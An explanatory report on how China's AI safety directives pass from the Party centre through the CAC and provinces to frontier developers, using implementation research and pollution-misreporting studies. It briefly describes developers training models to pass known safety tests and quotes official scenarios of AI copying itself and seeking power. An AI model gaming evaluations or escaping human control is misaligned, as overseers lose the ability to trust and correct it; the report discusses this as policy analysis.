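# How China's central AI safety directives reach its frontier developers

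## Who makes AI rules in China and who must follow them

China regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through several levels of institutions. The Communist Party's top leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, together called "the centre", set the aims. Ministries and regulators turn those aims into rules, standards committees write the technical requirements, and provincial and city offices deal with the companies that build the models. The centre has repeatedly said that AI should be "safe and controllable". For companies that train frontier models, the country's most capable general-purpose systems, this aim might affect which tests engineers run, which data they discard, or whether anyone holds back a release, but it might also change very little.

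China regulates AI through a mix of laws, agency rules and technical standards, and has no dedicated AI law in force, according to *AI laws and regulation in China* by the law firm CMS. The State Council included a draft AI law in its 2023 work plan, and the legislature had AI items on its 2024 and 2025 agendas, but no official draft had appeared by December 2025. A central directive can therefore be anything from a leader's speech to a clause in a law on another subject, and its effect depends a good deal on who has to pass it on.

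### Party, ministries and provinces

At every level of Chinese government, the Party ranks above the state. A minister answers to the premier, and both answer to the Party leadership. The Party directs work that cuts across ministries through commissions, which are standing groups of senior leaders. Two matter most for AI, judging by the profiles of officials in Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Cai Qi, the fifth-ranking member of the Politburo Standing Committee and in effect Xi Jinping's chief of staff, has a seat on the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which oversees the internet. Ding Xuexiang, who ranks sixth, works through the Central Science and Technology Commission, which coordinates state-backed programmes in AI and chips. Officials who worry about AI's effect on public opinion and those who want growth from it have separate reporting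 lines that meet only near Xi.

Below the commissions, officials answer to both vertical and territorial authorities. Chinese officials call the vertical lines *tiao* (strips) and the territorial ones *kuai* (blocks). A strip runs from a ministry in Beijing to its counterpart in each province and on to the city bureau. A block is a province or city, where the local Party committee and government run nearly everything. The two overlap in the cyberspace office of Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek and Alibaba have their headquarters. The national internet regulator tells that office what the rules require, but the office belongs to the Zhejiang Party committee, which controls its appointments. If the regulator wants a strict reading and the province's leaders want their best-known companies to release products, the office's staff answer to both, but the provincial side decides their promotions.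 Customs avoids this problem because, unlike the internet regulator, it runs its own branches across the country.

Nor can a ministry simply overrule the province. Every organ in the Chinese bureaucracy has a rank, ministries and provinces hold the same one, and an organ can give binding orders only to those beneath it. A minister who wants a reluctant province to move has to persuade its leaders or go up to the State Council or the Party leadership, who outrank both. Sometimes the balance tilts further towards the territory: the Party secretaries of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong normally sit on the Politburo, and most ministers do not. The same equality holds in law. A ministry's rule and a provincial government's rule have equal force, and the State Council decides when they conflict. (Political scientists who describe China as "fragmented authoritarianism", a system in which bargaining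 among such equals reshapes policy, start from this arrangement.)

### How binding each kind of document is

Chinese AI policy comes in at least seven kinds of document, and English-language coverage tends to call all of them "rules". In descending order of legal force:

| Instrument | Who issues it | Force on a company | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding; outranks everything below | Cybersecurity Law, with its provision on AI development and security |
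| State Council regulation | State Council; the premier signs | Binding, within the limits of the laws | Network Data Security Management Regulations, on securing training data |
| Departmental rule | A ministry or regulator, often several jointly | Binding, within the limits of laws and regulations | Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023 |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | State Council, or a body with its authorisation | Binding technical requirement | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content |
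| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The national standardisation authority | Voluntary on paper | GB/T 45654-2025, basic security requirements for generative AI services |
| Guidance | Ministries, committees, sometimes the State Council itself | No direct legal duty | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 |
| Speech | A leader | None in law | Xi's address to the World AI Conference, July 2026 |

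National laws take longer to make than departmental rules. The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2023) normally requires three readings for a bill before the Standing Committee and at least 30 days of public comment on the draft. An agency can write a departmental rule much faster, which probably helps explain why the main rule on generative AI takes that form and has "interim" in its title. But departmental rules are weaker. An agency cannot use one to create new duties for companies without some basis in a law or a State Council regulation or decision, and the Interim Measures rely on older statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law, for most penalties.

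Rank also affects deadlines, because a law that calls for a supporting regulation triggers one and a speech does not. The responsible body has one year to write the regulation, unless the law sets another limit, and must explain itself to the Standing Committee if it fails.

Standards sit slightly outside this hierarchy because their force comes from the National People's Congress's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Nobody may provide a service that fails a mandatory standard, while the state only "encourages" companies to adopt recommended ones. Recommended standards can still constrain companies, because companies must announce which standards they follow and what they sell must then meet them. Regulators can also judge a model against a recommended standard when they review it before public launch, which makes the standard close to mandatory for the applicant.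 CMS similarly advises clients that recommended standards drawing on international ones impose no duty in principle, but that companies commonly treat them as a reference for compliance.

State Council documents also differ in legal rank. The council's August 2025 opinions on the "AI+" initiative, a plan to spread AI through the economy, are a policy document, not a regulation. They set priorities for ministries and provinces, and a company cannot violate them as it can the Interim Measures.

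For officials, the documents with the most political weight usually have the least legal force. Xi's speech binds no company, but an official who ignores it takes a larger career risk than one who is slow to apply a recommended standard. Engineers don't have to care about the speech until it is turned into a less prestigious document with more legal force, and much of its original meaning can be lost in the process.

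### The Cyberspace Administration of China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, turns most central AI directives into rules. Other bodies also regulate AI, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which handles industrial policy, but CMS identifies the CAC as the lead authority on rulemaking and enforcement.

The CAC is both a state regulator and a Party office. As a regulator, it issues rules that bind companies. The same organisation, with the same staff, is also the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission and serves the Party leaders who sit on it. The CAC's director holds a third post as a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. Asia Society calls this a "triple hat" that ties AI regulation directly to the control of information.

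Zhuang Rongwen has held that title since 2018, and he still held it at the start of December 2026. His article *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (庄 [Zhuang], 2026), roughly "Serving the country and benefiting the people through better governance of the online ecosystem", lists all three titles in its byline. The Party journal *Qiushi* published the article, and the CAC reposted it on 1 December. In September 2026 the State Council appointed Zhang Yongjun as a deputy director in place of Niu Yibing, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026).

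Between 2021 and 2025, the CAC ran more than 60 special campaigns, removed 828 million items of "illegal and undesirable information" and took action against 170 million accounts, according to Zhuang's article, translated in *2026: PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items* (Cowhig, 2026). Zhuang also describes the agency's job as widening from information alone to data, algorithms, large models and AI agents. The regulator now responsible for frontier models therefore began by policing content, and took on the models because they produce content. Asia Society notes that China has no agency specifically tasked with evaluating the severe risks of the most capable systems. The technical institutes that can test for such risks lack the authority to act on what they find.

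### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and Chinese has no everyday pair of words that separates the two. In AI policy it can cover political content, data leaks, hacking, dependence on foreign suppliers, help with building weapons, and loss of control, which means an AI system acting outside human direction in a way people cannot readily correct. English translations vary. The 2025 standard in the table above has "security" in its usual English title, while the governance framework has "safety". Both Chinese titles use *anquan*, and the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) worked on both documents.

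Translating *anquan* as "safe" or "secure" can change the meaning of a policy sentence. Near the end of his article, Zhuang calls on regulators to 确保新技术新应用安全可控, and the grammar allows either translation. "Ensure that new technologies and applications are safe and controllable" is a goal that a researcher worried about loss of control would readily endorse. The other reading is "secure and controllable". In 2014, Chinese banking regulators used the same final four characters, *anquan kekong*, in a push for bank computer systems that did not leave the country exposed to foreign suppliers.

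Just before that sentence, Zhuang names three dangers of new technology: inaccurate information, ethical failures, and technology slipping "out of control". His examples are deepfakes, disinformation, poisoned training data, criminals exploiting autonomous agents, and recommendation algorithms that trap or addict their users. He gives no example of a system that escapes human direction. His remedies are filing, assessment, monitoring and response, which are tools the CAC already has. Because the article is about the online ecosystem, its focus on content is weak evidence of what Zhuang thinks about frontier risks in general, but it is decent evidence of what "out of control" means in his agency's ordinary work.

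Visitors to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 heard both meanings. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a leading AI safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that the working definition of safety was security and control of information, with little attention to chemical or biological misuse. These contacts are unnamed and were talking at a conference, but their account fits the CAC's history. It does not fit all of TC260's work, because the second version of the governance framework explicitly covers loss of control and misuse in cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear domains. The wider meaning therefore appears in official documents, but mostly in those with the least legal force. A company can meet a binding *anquan* requirement by filtering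 political content without ever testing whether its model would help someone make a pathogen.

### The developers and their home cities

DeepSeek is the best-known Chinese frontier developer abroad, but by mid-2026 it was one of several. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) names Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI (which uses the name Z.ai abroad) and Alibaba alongside it, and cites assessments that put leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models. MiniMax, ByteDance and Tencent also train large general-purpose models. Each company deals first with the cyberspace office of the province or province-level city where it is based.

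| Developer (models) | Home city | Local office above it | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | Zhejiang | Private; founder Liang Wenfeng in control |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Hangzhou | Zhejiang | Listed in New York and Hong Kong |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | Beijing | Beijing | Venture-backed; Alibaba among the investors |
| Z.ai / Zhipu (GLM) | Beijing | Beijing | Listed in Hong Kong; grew out of Tsinghua University |
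| ByteDance (Doubao) | Beijing | Beijing | Private |
| MiniMax | Shanghai | Shanghai | Listed in Hong Kong |
| Tencent (Hunyuan) | Shenzhen | Guangdong | Listed in Hong Kong |

None of the seven is a state-owned enterprise in the usual sense, but Graylin and colleagues describe DeepSeek as "now partially state-owned". That would matter if it gave the central authorities a way to influence the company without going through the regulators. The claim is true, but it is easy to read too much into it. When they wrote, DeepSeek had closed one outside funding round, of about 51 billion yuan in June 2026. State investors supplied 2% of that round, according to Zhidongxi's (智东西) *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information. That is roughly what the national AI fund alone contributed.

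The second round, in October, brought in far more state money. State investors, including China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life, contributed about 27% of the round's 105.5 billion yuan. Corporate records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) show that all the second-round investors together hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through one partnership. If stakes are proportional to contributions, state investors hold a little under 5% of the company through that partnership, plus a very small stake from the June round.

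Those shares carry almost no voting rights. The second-round investors have no votes, as Guo Wenqing (郭文青, 2026) reports in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, and among first-round investors only the national AI fund does. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, read the June deal as a consolidation of Liang's control, and the October terms did not weaken it. At ByteDance, by contrast, a state-backed entity has held just 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary since 2021, but that stake came with a board seat. State shareholders may still influence Liang informally, and DeepSeek has reasons to keep officials happy because it needs scarce chips and a stock-market listing. But on the public record the central authorities cannot outvote him, so a safety directive has to reach DeepSeek the way it reaches the others, through rules and the officials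 in Zhejiang who apply them.

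## What research on Chinese policy implementation says to check

Officials in Zhejiang or Beijing can pass on a safety directive intact, soften it, turn it into something else or fail to act on it. Political scientists have studied these outcomes in China since the 1980s, mostly in policies on dams, rural taxes, birth control and pollution. None of the studies below deals with AI, but they are still useful because the officials who handle AI work in the same hierarchy and build similar careers in it.

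### Bargaining between agencies

Lieberthal and Oksenberg (1988), in *Policy Making in China*, introduced the theory of fragmented authoritarianism and based it on three areas of energy policy, which were oil development from 1959 to 1984, Beijing's dealings with the provinces, and the Three Gorges Dam. Water officials wanted the dam to control floods. The city of Chongqing wanted a reservoir deep enough for large ships to reach its docks, while Sichuan province would lose farmland and have to resettle people. None of them could give the others orders, so the plan, including the reservoir's water level, kept changing as its backers tried to win over one body after another.

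Lieberthal explained the mechanism more fully in his introduction to Lieberthal and Lampton's *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (1992). He attributed it partly to equal rank and partly to the reforms that began in the late 1970s. Local governments gained money from outside the central budget, so they could give less weight to Beijing's wishes. Leaders also punished officials less for backing the losing side of an argument, which made officials more willing to argue. An agency that can block a policy can then demand something in return for its consent, often changes to the policy.

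Lieberthal warned that the bargaining model rested on evidence from only one of six groups of bureaucracies, the economic agencies, where foreign scholars had good access. Contributors to the 1992 book who looked at personnel, education and the military found much less bargaining. Lieberthal concluded that officials bargain when tangible resources are at stake and the policy leaves room for a deal. MIIT is an economic ministry, while the CAC belongs to the Party's propaganda system. This suggests that officials will bargain hard over an AI safety rule that threatens investment or growth, and less over a rule on political content.

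Lynn Paine's chapter on schools in the same book may be the closest match for AI safety. She called education's product "mushy", because nobody can tell in the short run what an investment in it has achieved. In a process she called "groping", the centre set vague standards, localities applied them flexibly, and both sides adjusted as they went.

Mertha (2009), in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, kept the theory but added more participants. By the 2000s, journalists, non-governmental organisations and officials with only a marginal role in a policy had learned to use divisions between agencies to influence it. In 2003 a state-run power company, Huadian, was rushing to get State Council approval for a chain of dams on the Nu River before an environmental impact law took effect on 1 December. Mou Guangfeng, an official at the environmental agency, felt powerless to stop the project and turned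 to an activist, Wang Yongchen. Activists found sympathetic scientists, organised a petition and brought in the press. Huadian missed its deadline, and in February 2004 Premier Wen Jiabao suspended the project.

Opponents of a dam at Dujiangyan did even better. They presented the dam as a threat to a 2,000-year-old irrigation works, which gave the culture ministry a reason to step in, and Sichuan's government cancelled it. At Pubugou, at least 50,000 residents occupied a dam site over poor compensation, but the authorities cracked down and construction was delayed by only a year. Mertha argues that opponents win when they can attach their cause to a goal that another part of the state already holds. Anyone in China who wants developers to test for frontier risks has a similar opportunity, because *anquan* is an official goal broad enough to include those risks.

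### Which orders local officials obey

Bargaining explains how a policy changes before it is implemented locally, but not why the same township official would follow one order exactly and ignore the next. *Selective policy implementation in rural China* (O'Brien and Li, 1999) found that officials made villagers pay taxes, accept cremation and have fewer children, all unpopular demands. The same officials ignored popular rules against excessive fees and the use of force.

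O'Brien and Li trace this to how the Party manages its officials, or cadres. Each level of government manages the leaders one level down, so a township leader has to please the county and can largely ignore Beijing. The county judges him by targets, and births and tax receipts are easier to count than restraint. The end of Mao-era mass campaigns had also removed one way for villagers to put pressure on cadres.

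The centre may still be in control when local officials obey selectively. Maria Edin drew on some 150 interviews for *State Capacity and Local Agent Control* (2003) and argued that the Party can get its priority policies carried out when it wants to. Officials' performance contracts separated soft targets from hard ones, and failure on a few top-priority targets could cancel out good results on everything else. On this reading, a neglected policy is often one that the leadership itself ranks low. If a Chinese developer never tests whether its models can help with biological weapons, the reason may be local resistance, or it may be that nobody above the local office has made such testing a priority.

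Vague wording makes a policy easier to neglect. In Lieberthal and Lampton's book, Melanie Manion studied the policy of retiring elderly cadres and found that the officials in the middle treated a flexible or ambivalent policy as no policy at all. They acted when the wording was clear enough to reduce their own risk.

Richard Matland, a political scientist, combined vagueness with conflict in a 1995 model that is not specific to China:

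| Is the goal clear? | Do people disagree about it? | Matland's name for the result | What mostly decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Little | Administrative implementation | Whether officials have the resources |
| Yes | A lot | Political implementation | Who has the power to force the issue |
| No | Little | Experimental implementation | Who happens to be involved locally |
| No | A lot | Symbolic implementation | The strength of local coalitions |

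China's standard for labelling AI-generated content is close to the administrative type, because it is specific and companies have little reason to fight it. A call to prevent loss of control is vague. As long as following it requires no sacrifice, few people will object, and each company will do something different. If it ever meant delaying a release, conflict would rise while the goal stayed vague. The model would then predict token compliance from most companies and real effort where safety has strong local supporters.

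Inspections from above do not necessarily fix this. In 2010 the sociologist Zhou Xueguang described how township governments and their supervising counties worked together to get through inspections by higher levels. The county was supposed to catch the township's failures, but it would share the blame for them, so it helped to hide them. Zhou concluded that more pressure from the centre can produce more collusion. O'Brien, commenting on this line of research, said that Chinese governance depends on "countless accommodations among the powerful". A provincial office that supervises a famous AI company could easily be in the county's position.

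When routine enforcement fails, Chinese leaders often turn to a campaign. They pick one problem, set a deadline and order several agencies to drop other work. A campaign avoids slow bargaining because everyone knows what the leadership wants that month, but officials return to their old priorities once the leadership's attention moves on. BIV, a Vancouver business newspaper, reported on a study of 189 Chinese cities during their annual political meetings, when local leaders want clear skies. The air quality index, on which lower is better, was 4.8% below its usual seasonal level during the meetings, but readings in the five days afterwards were 8.2% higher. The CAC also runs campaigns against misuse of AI, and the number of items removed during one is weak evidence of what companies do the month after.

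### What officials delivered when the centre measured pollution

Interviews can show why officials neglect a policy, but they can't measure how much they neglect it. Two pollution studies measure this neglect among officials whose careers depended on a pollution reading.

In the 1990s China's environment ministry built monitoring stations along the major rivers, at sites it picked mainly for hydrological reasons. In 2003 it set targets for the readings, and the central government began to tie local leaders' promotion to them. A station can detect only pollution from upstream, so a mayor gains from cleaning up a factory just above the station but not from cleaning up an identical one just below it.

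He, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, used this quirk to compare factories on either side of 161 stations between 2000 and 2007. Their data covered 17,726 industrial firms and, in a separate set, 9,797 large polluters. They fitted one line to the upstream firms and another to the downstream firms, by distance from the station, and measured the gap between the lines at the station. Firms just upstream and just downstream should otherwise be much alike, so the gap is an estimate of the effect of stricter enforcement.

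In polluting industries, upstream firms got at least 24% less output from the same labour and capital. Their emissions of organic pollution, measured as chemical oxygen demand, were 52% to 57% lower. They had bought treatment equipment and cut operating hours. The productivity gap appeared only within about five kilometres of a station, and firms in clean industries showed no gap.

The timing and the politics fit the promotion explanation well. The gap was close to zero from 2000 to 2002 and widened in 2003. The Party does not normally promote city leaders once they reach 57, and the gap was large where the city's Party secretary was young enough to hope for promotion but small and statistically insignificant where he was 56 or older. Upstream firms also paid more in pollution fees than downstream firms, though they polluted less.

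China's average water quality at monitored sites improved by more than 0.6 of a grade on a six-grade scale between 2002 and 2007, and many factories did clean up. But officials concentrated their efforts where water quality was monitored. Chen, Kahn and colleagues found that the focus on COD left local officials with little reason to cut lead, mercury, petroleum and phenol, which do more harm.

With air pollution, local officials had a cheaper option, because cities reported their own readings. The centre counted "blue-sky days", on which the air pollution index was no higher than 100. From 2006 to 2010, a city with automated monitoring could earn up to 20 points for air quality in an annual assessment. If *p* is the share of blue-sky days in the year, its score was

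20 × (*p* − 30%) / 55%

for any *p* between 30% and 85%, with zero below that range and the full 20 above it. One extra blue-sky day was therefore worth about a tenth of a point. A day at 99 counted as much as a day at 40, and a day at 101 counted for nothing.

*Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang 2013, published in final form in 2014) checked daily pollution data from 113 cities between 2001 and 2010 for signs of cheating at the limit. Weather and traffic vary too much for any city to stop its pollution at an exact level, so days just over the limit should be about as common as days just under it. The test subtracts the logarithm of the frequency just below the limit from the logarithm of the frequency just above it. The result should be roughly zero if the data are honest, while a clearly negative number suggests that days just over the limit are missing from the data.

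For PM10, the airborne particles that caused most bad-air days, 61 cities failed the test, or 55% of the sample. Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which rarely caused bad-air days, showed no such pattern. Suspicious readings were more common on days with good visibility, when false numbers are hardest to spot. In Chengdu in 2007, 52 days fell just under the limit and none fell just over, according to TIME's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*.

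Ghanem and Zhang call their evidence suggestive. Their test would flag about 5% of honest cities by chance, and it misses a city that subtracts a fixed amount from every reading. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) offers stronger evidence of misreporting. It studied the switch to stations that sent their data straight to Beijing. Across 654 stations in 123 cities, reported PM10 rose by 35% right after the switch, though the instruments for PM10 had not changed and satellite measurements showed no jump. When each city was analyzed separately, 33 of 74 appeared to have been underreporting.

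Officials deliver what the centre can measure, and sometimes they improve only the measured figure. The river studies show real but uneven change, and the air data show how officials can meet a target on paper. A developer could likewise respond to a safety test by making real but uneven improvements, or by passing it only on paper.

Better instruments make data harder to falsify, but people adapt to them. *Environmental Regulation and Firm-Level Productivity* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2018) reports a larger productivity gap around automatic water stations than around manual ones, probably because officials could no longer easily alter the readings. Yet Respiratory Therapy, a trade magazine, reported on research that found underreporting of air pollution in four of five cities tested between 2015 and 2017, after automation. Officials can also improve readings temporarily without falsifying them.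 The 2018 paper describes a city government's internal order of December 2017 that temporarily shut a list of polluting firms and tied their reopening to the readings at three monitoring stations. Outside experts are not always a safeguard either. An environmental researcher quoted in Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) complained of technology and consulting firms that made money by helping manufacturers alter their data.

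### Centralisation and deliberate vagueness

Much of this research describes China before Xi Jinping took power in 2012, and he has since centralised authority. *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (Lim 2021, Japan Forum on International Relations) describes a shift from trial and error with considerable local autonomy under Deng Xiaoping to sweeping reforms coordinated by the Party centre. Some scholars want to drop the theory of fragmented authoritarianism altogether. Brødsgaard prefers "integrated fragmentation", arguing that scholars after 1989 paid too much attention to the forces pulling the system apart and too little to the Party's role in holding it together.

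The objection is partly right. Xi can settle disputes between ministries faster than his predecessors could, and the centre used the air monitoring network to take control of information that local officials had misused. But the misreporting of 2015 to 2017 and the shutdown order of December 2017 both happened well into his rule. Research by He and colleagues goes further and blames centralisation itself for some of the distortion. The more an official's career depends on a single numerical target set from above, the more he will neglect whatever that target leaves out. Centralisation probably makes a response to a directive more likely without making it much easier for Beijing to tell whether the response is real.

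A different objection is that the vagueness may be deliberate. Sebastian Heilmann argued in 2008 that China's leaders often set an aim, let selected localities experiment before they write the national law, and then spread what works. The Party calls this method going "from point to surface". Yuen Yuen Ang describes a related pattern, "directed improvisation", in which some central directives clearly permit, some clearly forbid, and some are deliberately ambiguous so that local officials will adapt them. Xue and Zhao (2018), in *Truncated Decision Making and Deliberative Implementation*, found something similar in coal mining reform, where leaders decided quickly under pressure and the real deliberation took place while officials carried out the decision. Xue went on to chair a national expert committee on AI governance, so people close to AI policy know this argument well.

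If Heilmann and Ang are right, a difference between what a directive asks for and what a company does may be an experiment in progress. Neglect looks the same from outside, at least for a while, but in an experiment someone in Beijing eventually compares the results, picks a version and writes it into a more binding document. If guidance documents keep repeating a phrase about loss of control and no one makes it a requirement, the case that the flexibility is deliberate gets weaker each year.

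### How AI differs from pollution

China has hundreds of thousands of factories but only a handful of companies that train frontier models. That should make supervision easier, since the CAC can quickly summon all of them, but it also gives each company more influence. The study by He and colleagues found no significant effect of monitoring on state-owned firms, perhaps because such firms can resist a city government. Its sample of these firms was small, but a private company could be similarly protected if a province regards it as its best hope of growth.

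AI also changes much faster than the systems used to check it. In 2003, China tied officials' promotions to water-quality readings from stations it had built in the 1990s. It built its automatic air-monitoring network from 2012 to 2014, after a decade of doubtful data. Chinese developers release new models every few months, so a test can be out of date before regulators agree on it.

The most important difference is what regulators know. An environment ministry can put a sensor in a river without asking the factory, and chemists agree on what it should detect. There is no agreed measure of whether a model is safe from loss of control, and most of the people best able to invent one work for the developers. A regulator can query a finished model, but it needs the company's help to see training data, internal test results or unreleased models. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone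 can download, are a partial exception because outsiders can test them at length. But a company that knows roughly what a test contains can still train its model to pass, much as a mayor who knows where a monitoring station is can manipulate its readings.

Regulators also cannot take daily readings of AI safety as they can of water quality. Polluted rivers do harm every day, but the worst AI accidents may happen once or never, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety. These differences all make safety harder to measure than pollution, so the pollution studies probably understate how far reported compliance with an AI directive can diverge from the directive's purpose.

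### Six questions for any directive

Together, the research gives six things to find out about a directive on AI safety before deciding whether it worked.

1. What did the centre ask for, and how bindingly? The exact Chinese wording matters, including which sense of *anquan* the context supports, and so does the type of document. Manion's officials treated an ambivalent policy as no policy, and a company's lawyers are likely to do the same with a vague phrase in a guidance document.

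2. Which body owns it? One agency may have clear responsibility, or several may share it and each be able to hold it up. An owner also needs authority over the people who have to act.

3. Is there a measurable requirement? If there is, the next thing to look at is the distance between the measure and the aim. COD was a reasonable measure of dirty water and still left out mercury.

4. Who checks, and can they? A checker needs access, technical skill and some independence from the result. A local office that would share the blame for a failure lacks the last of these, and so does a consultant whom the developer pays.

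5. What does failure cost? Officials and companies face different penalties. An official may lose a promotion, while a company may lose months before a launch. A large fine on paper means little if no one expects to pay it.

6. Did behaviour change, and would it have changed anyway? He and colleagues could answer this because they had nearly identical factories on the other side of the station. AI offers nothing as neat. The nearest substitutes are a developer's practice before and after a rule, its treatment of products that the rule does not cover, and the habits of foreign developers who never had to follow it. If a Chinese company starts testing for biological misuse in the same year as its American competitors, the directive may have had nothing to do with it.

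## Establishing what the central leadership has asked for

The evidence for what China's leaders want from AI developers is scattered across a Party decision, summaries of closed meetings, one article of a law and a few speeches. Nearly all of these give more space to growth than to safety.

### Reading the texts

The best guide to what the central leadership wants is who is speaking. Ng's *AI Policy in China* instead ranks policies by legal force, which is useful to a company's lawyers. A decision of the Party's Central Committee carries the most weight, because the whole leadership has agreed on its wording. The Politburo's study sessions come second. At these sessions, an expert lectures the country's 24 top officials, Xi speaks, and state media publish a summary. Individual speeches by Xi and Premier Li Qiang come third. A framework from TC260 is evidence of what lower-level officials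 and experts think the centre wants, but it is not a central directive.

Much of the wording recurs from text to text and reveals little. Ten days before the Politburo discussed AI in April 2025, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote in *Qiushi* that new technologies must be "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". The Politburo summary used the same formula, which AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based social enterprise Concordia AI, calls a well-known slogan. Because leaders can repeat a slogan for years without wanting anything new done, a new noun or verb is better evidence that they have changed their instructions.

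It also matters who is supposed to act. Chinese policy sentences often have no subject, so a leader can call for a "system" without naming the agency that should build it, and each agency can then leave the work to another.

### From the Third Plenum to Shanghai

In July 2024 the Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that usually deals with economic reform, and adopted a decision containing more than 300 reforms. One was "instituting oversight systems to ensure AI safety", in the translation that AI Safety in China uses, though *anquan* in the Chinese text could equally mean "security". It appears in a passage on public safety, shortly after food and drugs, biosecurity and cybersecurity. This suggests that the drafters saw AI as a hazard for the state to supervise as well as an industry to promote. They named no agency and no particular danger. The Central Committee wants all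 the reforms in the decision, including this one, finished by 2029.

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", a phrase the Chinese government had never used about AI. He asked for laws, policies, application norms and ethical guidelines, and for "systems for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". This was far more specific than the plenum's clause, since anyone can check whether an emergency-response system exists. But Xi did not say which dangers these systems should detect, and the official summary did not mention generative AI or artificial general intelligence.

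The lecturer that day, Zheng Nanning, is a computer vision expert who had rarely discussed large models in public. Three months later he warned that people could lose control of AI that recursively improves itself, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference. It is not publicly known whether he had given the Politburo the same warning.

The legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 and added an article on AI, Article 20, which took effect in January 2026. It commits the state to supporting AI research, supplying data and computing power, improving ethics guidelines, and strengthening risk monitoring, evaluation and *anquan* oversight. The article has more legal force than any other text discussed here, but it places no requirements on companies. It belongs to a chapter on how the state promotes cybersecurity, and AI Safety in China concludes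 that it creates no binding obligations for developers. The CAC could still cite it as the legal basis for a departmental rule, though such a general clause would be weak support for demanding requirements.

Loss of control entered the top leaders' statements in 2026. In January Xi raised it at a Politburo study session about future technologies in general. In June Li Qiang told the Summer Davos meeting in Dalian that humanity risked "losing control" if governments were slow to regulate AI, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). On 17 July, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai and used the word *shikong* (失控), "loss of control", about AI specifically. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, that she knew of no earlier case of him doing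 this. Xi also said that AI should "always remain under human control", and again called for laws, risk monitoring and emergency response.

China's leaders have raised AI safety at home as well as in front of international audiences. AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, describes the conference as a "shopfront" for presenting China's products and ideas on governance to international audiences. Li was also speaking at an international event, as was Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang when he warned in Davos in January 2025 of unrestrained competition in AI, a speech that AI Safety in China (2025) covered. But the January 2026 session was a Politburo meeting. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group also says, in the DigiChina collection, that Xi gave AI safety more attention than usual at a national science and technology conference a few days before he went to Shanghai. He would have had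 little reason to raise it there if he had only wanted to reassure foreigners.

The table separates what leaders kept asking for from what was new.

| Demand | Third Plenum, July 2024 | Study session, April 2025 | Cybersecurity Law, January 2026 | Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for AI development | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some form of safety oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
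| Risk monitoring | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New laws or rules on AI | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Early warning and emergency response | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prevention of loss of control | No | No | No | Yes |

Most of the practical content dates from April 2025, and Xi repeated it fifteen months later. He may have been dissatisfied with progress, or his speechwriters may just have reused approved language. The demand to prevent loss of control is newer and much vaguer. Xi set no test for it and named no agency to enforce it. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects the speech to lead to more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies can release, but this is not an instruction from Xi.

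### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The most detailed official account of AI risks is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. Under the CAC's guidance, the committee has issued a version every September since 2024, during China's national cybersecurity week. The national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting of the second version, with help from research institutes and companies.

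Framework 1.0, released in September 2024, covered risks inherent in the technology, such as biased training data and outputs that nobody can explain, and risks from its use, such as deepfakes and help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It also included a scenario similar to those in Western AI safety research. The drafters could not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and seek power, and so compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The framework came out almost two years before Xi used the word *shikong* about AI in Shanghai.

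Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, created a separate category for "derivative" risks, which are indirect effects on society such as unemployment. It also made the scenario of AI seeking power more specific, adding that AI might first make a sudden "leap" in intelligence, and it introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website later said this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

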